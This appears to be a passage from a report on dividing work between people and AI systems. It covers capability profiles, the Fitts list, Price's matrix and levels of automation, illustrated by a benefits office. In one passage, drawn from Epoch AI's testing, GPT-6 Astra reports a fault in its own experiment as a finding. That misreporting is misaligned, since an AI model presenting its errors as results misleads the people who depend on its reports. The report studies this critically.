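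Schmidbauer and Schlund (2022), in *Adaptive Task Sharing between Humans and Collaborative Robots in a Manufacturing Environment*, leave more of the allocation to the worker. Their method permanently assigns only two kinds of task. Tasks that would harm the worker go to the robot, and tasks the robot can't do go to the worker. The worker assigns the rest. In a factory study, 18 of 25 participants preferred this to a fixed split that gave the robot as much as possible. Participants were more satisfied with the allocation, but not significantly more satisfied with doing the work or with its result.

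The participants gave the robot some tasks they could do themselves, and they gave it manual tasks more often than checking tasks. The paraplegic participant wanted to keep a manual task that these workers might gladly have given away, so a designer can't assume that people want to do a task just because they can.

### Profiling what AI systems can do

Scales for reaching and lifting are little use for assessing an AI system that reads benefit applications. The office knows that its system decides 70% of unusual cases correctly, but it also needs to know whether the errors follow a pattern. If they are random, caseworkers have to check everything. If the system fails mainly when income is seasonal, the office can send those cases to a person and leave the rest to the system.

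Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, address this by measuring the abilities behind the score. They compare it to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps predict the next jump far better than knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts, because the bar may have been low for those attempts.

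To measure demand, the researchers started with 18 cognitive abilities, such as planning, working memory and understanding what other people think, and described six levels of demand for each, from 0 to 5. Two AI models then rated nearly 20,000 questions from existing AI tests against these descriptions. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the models' ratings disagreed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because hard questions tend to demand several abilities at once, which makes it difficult to tell which one caused a failure.

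A statistical model then estimates an AI system's level in each group from the questions it got right and wrong. The central quantity is capability minus demand, the capability delta with its sign reversed. The larger it is, the more likely the system is to answer correctly. When a question needs several abilities, the model gives extra weight to the weakest, so a strong memory only partly makes up for poor planning.

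In a check on 20 simulated systems, the method recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. But the researchers generated the simulated answers from the same model, so the check can't show that real AI systems combine their abilities the way the model assumes.

The researchers profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. All six had similar profiles, strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects that are out of view. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, outperformed the others mainly in planning and integrating information, and much less in knowledge.

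On the work side, 410 employees in six occupational fields each picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. Most activities relied on the same core of planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures. Social work drew more on understanding people, and analytical work more on recognising patterns.

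Prunty and colleagues then calculated how suitable each system was for each activity by averaging the system's abilities, weighted by the employees' points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities. The ranking hardly changes from one activity to another, so it would help an office choose which system to buy more than it would help divide up the work. When they also considered how important each activity was to the employees' jobs, the most promising uses were research, administration and data analysis. At one company, whose 35 respondents worked mostly in administration and customer service, the most promising were communication and research.

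The biggest weakness is that the employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work demands. Suppose an activity puts 60% of its weight on language and 40% on planning. A system with level 5 in language and level 2 in planning scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. A system with level 3.8 in both also scores 3.8. If the activity needs planning at level 3, only the second system can do it, even though their suitability scores are equal. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present the scores as a way to choose what to pilot.

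The researchers also profiled no human workers. The study can therefore rank AI systems for an activity, but it can't show whether a person would do the activity better, which anyone allocating functions needs to know. They suggest giving people a selection of the same questions, but a caseworker could not realistically answer 20,000 of them. The description of the work also has a human bias. People rarely notice mental processes that come easily to them, so few employees picked abilities such as keeping track of unseen objects, which an AI system may lack.

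An office should be careful about applying these profiles to an AI agent, because the researchers tested models on their own, mostly with text. A working agent often has tools and an external memory that can make up for the model's weaknesses. As with the paraplegic participant and the screw, the relevant shortfall is the one that remains once the help is in place.

### How fast the measurements change, and what they count

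Measurements of people usually stay valid for a while. Ranz and colleagues cite an estimate that dexterity falls by about 30% between the ages of 20 and 60. Training can raise an ability much faster than age lowers it, and people can lose skills they stop using, but an assessment of a caseworker will rarely be useless after a few months.

An assessment of an AI system can become outdated when a new version is released. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A factory that had ruled out the model for such work because of the first score would have had good evidence for its decision, but would have needed to reconsider it when the next version came out.

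Prunty and colleagues' design measures the agents and the work separately, so an office can profile a new model without asking its staff to describe their jobs again.

Results also depend heavily on what the tester counts. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and work that fell just short added nothing to its score.

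Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work and counts how many requirements they meet. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

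The missing 35% can include the most important part. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. Someone who checked only whether the report had a method, results and a conclusion might have given it a good mark.

Epoch got the same result the following month, when it tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore lead such an index and still not be good enough for a particular job.

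How capable a system looks can depend heavily on the unit being counted. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. A system that gets each part right 50% of the time completes about 0.1% of projects. At 65% it completes about 1%, and at 95% about 60%. If the system improved steadily on the parts, the number of finished projects would barely change for a long time and then rise sharply. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the actual figures would differ, but the share of projects finished will usually still be much lower than the share of parts done correctly.

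Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

The benefits office should choose its unit according to what happens to the AI system's output. If decision letters go straight to applicants, the office should count how many are entirely right, because a letter with the correct name, dates and rules but the wrong income is still a wrong decision. If a caseworker reviews every letter, the share of correct parts is more informative, but the office also needs to measure how long the caseworker takes to find and fix the errors, because repairing a letter that is 65% right may take longer than writing one from scratch.

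## Assigning each function: the standard methods

Once the benefits office has a list of functions and some measurements of its agents, it needs a rule for assigning the functions to the agents. The oldest rules can each be stated in one sentence. Most later methods either correct one of these rules or build a longer procedure around it.

### Three simple rules

Inagaki describes three rules for dividing functions between people and machines at design time. Under the first, leftover allocation, designers automate everything a machine can do and give people the rest. An engineer can apply this rule knowing only what is technically possible, without knowing anything about the people. Cummings (2014) writes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that the predominant view among engineers is to automate as much as possible, and that many of them regard the person as a disturbance to design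 out of the system.

Leftover allocation suits work that is dangerous or exhausting for people, provided the leftovers still make a sensible job, but often they don't. Inagaki points out that this method gives machines the manageable tasks and leaves people the troublesome ones. A caseworker might spend the whole day on burnt registries and angry phone calls, with no easy files in between.

The rule also depends on what "can" means. The office's AI system can produce a decision for all 1,000 applications, so leftover allocation, taken literally, would leave the caseworkers no decisions to make, even though the system gets 30% of the unusual cases wrong. The office has to set a minimum standard of performance before the rule is useful.

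Economic allocation divides the work in the way that costs least to build and run. It requires wages, prices and a workload forecast, and a function goes to a person if hiring someone is cheaper than automating it. This can suit a firm whose mistakes are cheap to correct. But the people's share may be monotonous, and Inagaki gives the example of Charlie Chaplin tightening bolts in *Modern Times*. Their share may also consist of unrelated pieces, which makes it easy for people to assume that the machine is handling something it isn't.

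The result depends heavily on which costs the office counts. Suppose a decision costs €0.50 when the AI system makes it and €20 when a caseworker does, and each wrong decision costs somebody €600. The accuracy figures are the same as earlier, with perfect sorting.

| Who decides | Processing cost per day | Wrong decisions | Cost including errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system decides everything | €500 | 108 | €65,300 |
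| Caseworkers decide everything | €20,000 | 104 | €82,400 |
| Split by type of case | €4,400 | 72 | €47,600 |

An office that counts only processing costs would let the AI system decide everything. If it also counts the cost of errors, splitting by type is cheapest, and it beats full automation whenever a wrong decision costs more than about €108. However, much of the €600 cost falls on applicants who lose their rent money, so it may not appear in the office's budget.

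Comparison allocation gives each function to whichever agent performs it better, as Ranz and colleagues' scoring method does for factory tasks. It takes more account of people than the other two rules, but Inagaki shows that it fails when one person is given too many functions. Suppose people are better than the machine at ten tasks. A person given one of them will do it easily, and may manage two. With three or four, some tasks won't get done, and the machine would have been the better choice for those even though it is worse at them. People also get tired and bored, even when doing things they do well.

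Economists would fix the comparison rule by using comparative advantage, which takes into account how much better one party is at each job. Suppose a caseworker gets a full account from 90% of the applicants they interview and the AI system gets one from 50%, while 98% of the caseworker's letters and 96% of the system's are correct. The comparison rule gives both jobs to the caseworker. If the caseworker has time for only one, they should do the interviews, because giving the system the letters loses two correct letters in every 100, while giving it the interviews loses 40 full accounts in every 100.

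### The Fitts list

The best-known comparison of people and machines comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It contains eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint and discuss. Five give the advantage to machines:

- responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly
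- doing repetitive, routine work
- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
- doing many different things at once

People have the advantage in the other six: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment.

Fitts and nine co-authors wanted a general answer to how people and machines should share responsibility in a future air traffic system, and said they were trying not to be too specific. They wrote only about "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter. They doubted that people could successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown, and they expected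 pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some manual skill.

Later readers often left out these hedges, and sometimes the original list too. For example, the table that Cummings prints as Fitts's list compares eight attributes, including speed and power output, and looks quite different from the eleven statements.

### The human strengths in late 2026

The human half of the list has aged much more than the machine half.

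| Human strength in 1951 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Machines lead wherever somebody has installed a suitable sensor |
| Perceiving patterns | Machines match or beat people at many well-defined tasks, less reliably in unfamiliar conditions |
| Improvising | AI agents improvise well in software, but less reliably in physical work |
| Remembering and recalling | Machines lead for anything recorded, while people also know things that nobody wrote down |
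| Reasoning inductively | Machines lead when there are many examples to learn from |
| Exercising judgment | People still lead in much professional work, by a margin that varies with the task |

Some of these changes had already happened by 2011, when de Winter and Dodou pointed to machines that beat people at face recognition and lip-reading under certain conditions. The 1951 report said nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning does this by drawing general rules from particular cases.

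Machines' ability to improvise has improved more recently. Agents such as Claude Code now break a goal into steps on their own and change their approach when a step fails. In physical work, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% with a simulated robot, but even that would be too low for many factories.

The evidence for a human lead in judgment comes mainly from work like Epoch AI's. None of the models it tested met its standard for employees, and GPT-6 Astra treated a fault in its own experiment as a finding. But the 11 tasks came from one research group and are weak evidence about judgment in a benefits office. A review by NRC staff, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), also leaves the matter unsettled. It states that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks once considered uniquely human, and later that machines cannot yet develop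 judgment and expertise, but it tests neither claim.

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) presented the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering master's students and, through a crowdsourcing service, to 2,948 people from 103 countries. The respondents thought that machines surpassed people at detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities in which the list had rated people higher. They thought people were still better at improvisation, induction and judgment.

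The survey measures opinion rather than performance, and it predates today's language models. Someone thinking of a microphone will also answer the question about faint sounds differently from someone thinking of a laptop. De Winter and Hancock note that the 1951 report anticipated some of the apparent disagreements.

The benefits office can still use the list as a reminder of what to measure. But the list is a poor substitute for measuring, because an assignment based on it may rely on a human advantage that has disappeared since 1951.

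### Does comparing people with machines make them replaceable?

Nehemiah Jordan, a critic of the list, accepted in 1963 that its facts were correct but thought comparing people with machines was a mistake. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe a person's work in a machine's terms, such as speed and accuracy. Jordan argued that, to the extent people become comparable to machines, machines can replace them. In 1987 James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, described the problem as a paradox. A machine should do any task that somebody can describe exactly, and the remaining tasks need a person's flexibility, which is itself ill-defined, so the list doesn't help assign either kind.

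Fitts had reached a similar conclusion in 1962. He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a machine that performs it at least as well. If machines couldn't perform a function, that only showed how little psychologists knew. Fitts described the 1951 effort as falling into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called it trivial and somewhat misleading.

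According to de Winter and Dodou, Reason's paradox fails because the human strengths on the list include abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This reply is weaker now that machines have acquired much of that ability. But the way they acquired it also undermines the paradox. Engineers trained machines to recognise faces from examples, without first describing exactly how people do it, so a machine may be able to perform a task that nobody can specify.

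Jordan's argument needs a different answer, which is that comparing two agents doesn't by itself make one of them redundant. The office's figures, for example, compare caseworkers and the AI system on the same scale, and the comparison favours keeping caseworkers for unusual cases.

But if the next version of the system handled unusual cases better than the caseworkers, the same comparison would favour replacing them. The office could then keep them only for other reasons, such as a law requiring a person to decide refusals. Jordan was right to the extent that accuracy alone cannot justify keeping staff once the machine is more accurate than they are.

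### The list as a description

De Winter and Dodou defend the list mainly by arguing that it works better as a scientific theory than as a design method, which is how critics judge it. A theory of function allocation should explain and predict how designers divide work. They assess the list against six criteria for scientific models, including simplicity and fit with the evidence, and conclude that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function if the machine surpasses the person and otherwise leave it to the person. As evidence, they cite the usual arrangement in control rooms, where computers collect data and run routine controls while operators diagnose and plan.

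They also argue that the alternatives have problems. Detailed mathematical models tend to have narrow applications. One calculates a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, then uses it to set how long to delay messages from the car's systems, but it may not hold outside the laboratory. Theories that emphasise cooperation between people and machines have broader scope, but don't help designers decide whether to automate a particular function. Sidney Dekker and David Woods go further and want designers to stop asking "who does what" altogether.

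The defence has some merit, but engineers who learned the list may divide work the way it suggests, so the match between list and practice could partly reflect the list's influence. De Winter and Dodou also concede that some of the eleven statements may no longer hold. If improvements in machines can reverse a statement, the only lasting prediction is that the better performer gets the work, which is the comparison rule. Even if the list correctly describes how engineers divide work, that doesn't show they divide it well.

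### A matrix with two scores

Comparing a person with a machine shows which is better at a function, but not whether either is good enough. Pulliam and colleagues' method for nuclear plants therefore scores the two separately. A single comparative score could hide the difference between sorting objects slowly by size, which both do very well, and weighing many competing values, which neither is well suited to do.

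The two scores place each function in a matrix, often called Price's matrix after H. E. Price, who co-developed the method. To express its logic in symbols, let *x* be the person's score, *y* the machine's score, *m* the lowest acceptable score, and *k* the ratio at which one agent counts as clearly better.

| Region | Condition | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine is acceptable | y ≥ m, x < m | Automate |
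| Only the person is acceptable | x ≥ m, y < m | Give it to the person |
| Neither is acceptable | x < m, y < m | Redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |
| Both acceptable, one clearly better | y/x > k or x/y > k | Give it to the better agent unless something overrides this |
| Both acceptable and close | neither ratio exceeds k | Decide by cost, workers' preferences or proven designs |

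Pulliam and colleagues give no numbers for the boundaries because each score combines many qualities that are hard to measure. The benefits office has accuracy figures, so it can try *m* = 85% and *k* = 1.1.

Routine decisions fall in the last region. Caseworkers score 90 and the AI system 94, a ratio of about 1.04, so the office can choose on other grounds. Unusual decisions go to the caseworkers, since their score of 88 is acceptable and the system's 70 isn't. For forecasting an applicant's recovery, suppose the caseworkers score 60 and the system 65. Under the matrix, neither should make the forecast, whereas a simple comparison of scores would give it to the system.

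If the office raises *m* from 85% to 90%, neither agent is good enough to decide unusual cases. The office would then have to redesign the function, perhaps by having two caseworkers decide each case or by letting one caseworker delegate the arithmetic to the system. Choosing the standard is therefore as important as measuring the agents, and the choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision does.

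### From the matrix to a decision

The matrix is one part of a longer procedure. A team of engineers and human-factors specialists takes each function through a series of questions:

1. Must a machine do it? Reasons include radiation, a required speed beyond human ability, and a law or safety policy that demands automation. If so, the team checks that automation is feasible and affordable.
2. Must a person do it? Reasons include a law, a labour agreement, and the need for people to keep control of basic policy. If so, the team checks that a person is able to.
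3. If neither is mandatory, what sensing, thinking and action does the function require, and how well would each agent perform them? If different parts need different treatment, the team breaks the function up again.
4. Is one agent clearly better?
5. If not, should the agents share the steps, or should the crew take the function for another reason?

A mandatory assignment to an agent that can't do the job sends the function back for redesign, as would happen with the recovery forecast.

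The last question can lead the team to give operators functions that a machine would do equally well, since the operators are already present and paid for. These functions must be neither demeaning nor too difficult. The work keeps operators informed about the plant, which they need to be in an emergency, and may make their job more satisfying. The team also reconsiders functions it has already assigned to machines if automating them would leave the operators knowing too little.

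By the same reasoning, the office could give caseworkers 50 of the 800 routine files each day. Caseworkers are 4 percentage points less accurate on these files, so the office would make about two fewer correct decisions a day. But caseworkers would still know what an ordinary application looks like, which should help them recognise an unusual one.

The procedure relies on expert judgment because, in 1983, there were almost no performance data for mental work. The chair makes the final decision, even against the majority, and records the reasons and any important dissent. After provisionally assigning each function individually, the team reviews all the assignments together for cost, job satisfaction and whether people can cope with the combined demands. This review should catch the overload that the comparison rule misses.

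*Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* describes the method of Pulliam and colleagues as by far the most detailed guidance available, but criticises it for leaving out social factors. It gives the example of a crew that performs worse than the analysts expect because its members don't trust one another. Pulliam and colleagues call the problem intractable and promise only to treat it in an orderly and rational way. Their method makes it harder to overlook a function, but the quality of each assignment still depends on the experts' estimates.

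### Designing whole jobs

In complementary design, designers consider jobs from the start, rather than after most functions have an agent, as they do with the matrix. They work out how people and machines can make up for each other's weaknesses. KOMPASS, a complementary design method that Swiss researchers developed for automated factories, has criteria at three levels: the work system as a whole, each person's job, and the split between person and machine.

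For the whole system, designers ask whether a group has a complete piece of work and enough freedom to organise it. For each job, they look at variety, planning and chances to learn. For the split between person and machine, they ask whether the person can follow what the machine is doing, influence when and how the work happens, and take decisions.

A job in which the caseworker only signs refusals prepared by the AI system would do badly on nearly all of these criteria, however accurate the refusals were. The job would do better under KOMPASS if the caseworker followed an application from the first phone call to the decision and used the system along the way, which would also have helped the gardener.

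KOMPASS suits an organisation that is redesigning its jobs as well as its software. Evaluators extended it to study a parts-delivery system in an electricity meter factory, and concluded that a more flexible split between people and machines offered the greatest potential for improvement. But the criteria can conflict, and KOMPASS has no formula for trading variety against accuracy. Two careful teams could use the same criteria and automate different functions, so De Winter and Dodou's complaint about theories of cooperation partly applies.

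In *Function allocation in complex systems*, Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd focus more on who makes such trade-offs. They want allocation to be an explicit, transparent stage early in a project, with several groups taking part, including the system's future users. Participants should work from evidence, describe the options in terms of risk, and test them repeatedly against scenarios.

In the benefits office, caseworkers, applicants' representatives and the ministry might work through the earlier scenario in which applications double. The ministry would probably notice the backlog, and caseworkers would probably notice the outdated payslips. An engineer working alone could miss both. This approach suits systems that affect many people with different interests, but it takes time, and a powerful participant can dominate the discussion. It also needs a method like the matrix to produce options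 to discuss.

### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings offers engineers a quicker way to think about dividing work, based on the kind of thinking a task requires and how uncertain its conditions are. Three of the four kinds come from Jens Rasmussen. Skills are practised responses to feedback, such as holding an aircraft level. Rules are procedures for recognised situations, such as a checklist for an engine warning. Knowledge-based work requires a mental model of an unfamiliar situation. Cummings adds expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under very different conditions, so a pilot who has handled many failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same hours without any.

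Cummings assigns more work to people and less to computers as uncertainty grows. Skill-based tasks are the most suitable for automation if sensors are reliable, because people react about half a second late and struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Driverless mining trucks repeat their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the road unless engineers program in some variation. Rule-based tasks may also be suitable if the rules are well established and tested. In tasks that require knowledge or expertise, the computer should assist the person, mainly by organising and filtering information.

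In the 2009 emergency landing on the Hudson River, for example, the captain decided to put down on the water, while the flight-control system trimmed the aircraft and calculated the best gliding speed.

The ordering is out of date as a guide to what machines can do. Cummings wrote that computers could not yet do knowledge-based reasoning, and cited as an example of progress a program that recognised objects in unlabelled images with 15.8% accuracy. In Prunty and colleagues' profiles, factual knowledge is now among the AI models' strongest abilities. Many physical skills are still hard to automate. An office that automated skills first and knowledge last would probably get the order wrong in several places.

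Cummings's questions about uncertainty remain more useful. Designers should ask whether the machine receives all the data it needs, whether those data are reliable, and whether a person could make up for what is missing. In the gardener's case, a machine can easily average the income on the bank statements, but the statements don't show which period the law requires. Cummings observes that people often have trouble with rules because they fail to recognise which one applies, and that a machine can have the same problem. A machine that selects the wrong rule will consistently carry out the wrong procedure.

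### Combining the rules

Recent frameworks are attempts to combine these ideas into one procedure. Once the work is broken up as described earlier, *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* sets out three stages for allocating it. Designers first remove allocations that exceed an agent's abilities or break a rule on policy or cost. They then remove those that don't suit the current situation, for example because a system has failed. Finally, they choose among the rest, either by weighing criteria such as safety, efficiency and workload or by scoring how suitable each agent is.

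The early stages matter because the number of possible allocations grows very quickly with the number of functional units. Ten units, each of which can go to a person, a machine or both together, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible allocations. If the rules settle four units, 3⁶ = 729 remain. A computer can easily list all 59,049, but a design team can't seriously discuss even 729.

In the framework's sample scores for the last stage, a knowledge-based task that requires evaluation and judgment gets a suitability of 90 for a person and 30 for a machine. The person's suitability falls to 30 if their workload is high and to 0 if there isn't enough time. This answers part of Inagaki's objection, because a busy person no longer gets the task automatically.

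The numbers are only illustrations, but the framework bases its general comparison of people and machines on works that include the 1951 report and Cummings's article. An office that copied the 90 and the 30 would therefore bring old assumptions about AI into a calculation that looks modern. One of the sample rules also assigns the decision to a person for safety reasons. That may be a sensible policy, but it concerns authority and isn't evidence about who decides more accurately.

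Other recent methods calculate the split from models of workload, trust or risk. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, review several, and those they describe as validated or successfully tested were mostly tested in simulation. Simulation is a reasonable way to eliminate bad allocations cheaply, but it provides weaker evidence of how an allocation will work in an office where applicants lose documents and the software changes every few months.

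### What practitioners use and what regulators require

Practitioners have mostly kept to simple tools. De Winter and Dodou cite Older and colleagues' 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique. That finding is nearly 30 years old and does not show how well the list worked for them.

Dickerson and colleagues screened 8,729 later sources and kept 123. About 39% described qualitative methods, 24% quantitative ones and 27% a mixture. Quantitative methods had not become significantly more common over time. Few papers mentioned the Fitts list by name, but many still assigned routine work to machines and decisions to people.

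These percentages describe what researchers publish, which may differ from what designers do. The reviewers also skipped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results. This could have excluded central literature, but they recovered 44 sources by checking reference lists.

Official requirements don't guarantee a systematic allocation either. US defence regulations required a function-allocation step by the early 1980s, but when Pulliam's company searched the histories of recent defence projects before developing the nuclear method, it couldn't find one whose designers had allocated functions systematically across the whole system. The Department of Defense's human engineering handbook still treats allocation as a design process, and the generalized framework takes its definition from that handbook.

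Nuclear guidance is more demanding. The NRC's current review guidance, NUREG-0711 Revision 3 (2012), calls for applicants to allocate functions in a structured way and give technical reasons for the result. Its main technical basis for allocation is a 1983 literature review. Guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body for the electricity industry, closely follows Pulliam and colleagues' procedure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, also has guidance for assigning functions in new plants and examining existing assignments.

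The Fitts list does not cover some safety functions in new reactor designs, because they need neither a person nor a computer. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a burst tube in a steam generator. Automation normally shuts down the reactor, with an operator as backup. The operator then isolates the damaged generator, while natural circulation moves cooling water past the fuel. The NRC's October 2024 draft rule would require applicants to show how they divide safety functions between people and automation, and among active equipment, passive equipment and the reactor's inherent physical properties.

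A benefits office can remove a function in a similar way. If the tax authority already holds a reliable income figure, the office may not need anyone to calculate income from bank statements.

The office could also copy the nuclear practice of recording the reasons for each assignment. Suppose caseworkers decide unusual cases because the AI system was right on only 70% of them. When a new version arrives, the manager will know from the record to measure its accuracy on those cases again. If the reason was instead the applicant's right to a decision by a person, a better score won't change the assignment.

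## Setting the machine's share of each function

The methods described so far mostly give a whole function to a person or to a machine, but the two can also share it. The office's AI system might collect an applicant's bank statements and calculate their income, while a caseworker makes the decision. Designers have to choose both the agents for a function and its level of automation, which is how much of the function the machine performs.

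### Ten levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a report on how people and computers could jointly control undersea vehicles. It included a scale of ten levels for sharing a decision, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer lists all the options.
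3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then carries out the recommendation.
7. It acts by itself and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts by itself and ignores the person.

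The scale mixes several kinds of change. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person learns after the machine acts. Levels 5 and 6 involve the same machine analysis and recommendation but differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

Suppose ten caseworkers share the office's 800 routine files and work a seven-hour day. Each has 80 files, or just over five minutes per file if they do nothing else. At level 5, the files they don't reach stay undecided, and the manager can see the backlog grow. At level 6, the machine's decisions on those files go out at the end of the day, and nobody can tell from the letters which files a caseworker read.

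### Four stages

The ten levels mostly describe who chooses and who acts. They leave out the work of finding the facts and making sense of them, which takes up much of the day in a benefits office. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide a function into four stages, each with its own level of automation:

- acquiring information, such as payslips and bank statements
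- analysing it, for example to work out the applicant's income
- selecting a decision, such as granting or refusing the claim
- carrying it out, by sending the letter and starting the payment

The machine's share of one function can be set almost independently of its share of another. A hospital could let a machine diagnose a patient and leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor, or the other way round.

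Two systems can't always be ranked by how automated they are, because each has four levels to set. A system is more automated than another if its level is higher in some stages and at least equal in the rest. But suppose one system reads and analyses every document without recommending anything, while another reads only the application form and recommends a decision. The first has a higher level of analysis and the second a higher level of decision, and nobody has a scale for weighing one against the other.

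The stage also doesn't show how much the machine's work determines the outcome. For example, averaging the gardener's income counts as analysis, but it more or less decided the claim.

### Choosing a stage and a level

Parasuraman and colleagues also set out a procedure for choosing. The designer first picks the stages to automate and proposes a level for each. The next check is what this would do to the people involved, in four respects:

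- mental workload
- situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next
- complacency, which means checking too little because the machine is usually right
- loss of skill

If any of these looks bad, the designer changes the level of automation and checks again. Finally, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision or action would be, and may start over as a result.

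For a routine application, the manager proposes high automation for collecting and analysing documents, and level 5 for the decision, so the AI system recommends and a caseworker approves. This reduces the caseworker's workload but probably also their awareness, because a caseworker who reads a recommendation learns less about the applicant than one who works through the statements. Complacency is a serious risk because the system is right on 94% of routine files. About five of the 80 recommendations each caseworker receives are wrong, scattered among 75 correct ones. Caseworkers would also get more practice at checking decisions than at making them.

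For the last check, suppose a recommendation saves €10 of a caseworker's time per file and a wrong decision costs somebody €600, as before. Let *x* be the share of wrong recommendations that lead a caseworker into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The expected cost of these mistakes per file is the system's error rate × *x* × €600.

| Type of file | System's error rate | Expected cost per file | The recommendation pays if |
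|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6% | €36 × *x* | *x* is below about 28% |
| Unusual | 30% | €180 × *x* | *x* is below about 6% |

The same level of automation can therefore be sensible for routine files and reckless for unusual ones. The calculation leaves out the caseworkers' own mistakes that a correct recommendation would prevent, so it somewhat understates the machine's benefit. The office would have to measure *x* rather than assume it is low.

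A manager who takes all this seriously could still choose either of two designs. In the first, the AI system collects the documents and lays out the income month by month, and the caseworker alone decides. This takes more time, but the caseworkers know their files and could carry on if the software broke down.

The second raises the level for some decisions and lowers it for others. At level 7, the system grants clear claims by itself and informs the caseworkers. It sends any claim it wouldn't grant to a caseworker without a recommendation. The two are treated differently because a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home, while a wrong grant costs public money, and the office can look for wrong grants by checking a sample.

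The second design seems better if the office writes off overpayments that were its own fault. If it demands the money back a year later from people who have spent it, wrong grants also do serious harm, and the first design looks safer. Parasuraman and colleagues describe their model as an "objective basis" for such choices. The model gives two managers the same list of consequences to examine, but they still have to decide how much each consequence matters.

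### Better in routine running, worse after a failure

Designers using the procedure must predict how people will behave at each level. The best-known prediction is the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but worsens performance when it fails.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise it as support for both halves of the prediction. (DOA is the degree of automation, which rises with later stages and higher levels.)

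For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation, ranked the results, and compared the two orders using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three versions make three pairs. If performance rises with every increase in automation, all three pairs agree and τ is 1. If one pair is reversed, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. The averages were as follows.

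| Result | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine operation is the best supported of these findings. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain.

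The damage seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Judging by the individual results, the −0.90 comes from only two experiments. People often use this finding to argue for leaving the choice to a person, as the first design for the benefits office does.

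Kendall's tau also measures how consistently performance falls, but not how far. It could be −1 whether a breakdown delays someone by a second or kills them, so an office can't use these figures in a calculation like the one above. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments, and students may respond to a failure quite differently from people who have done a job for ten years.

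### The dispute over realistic work

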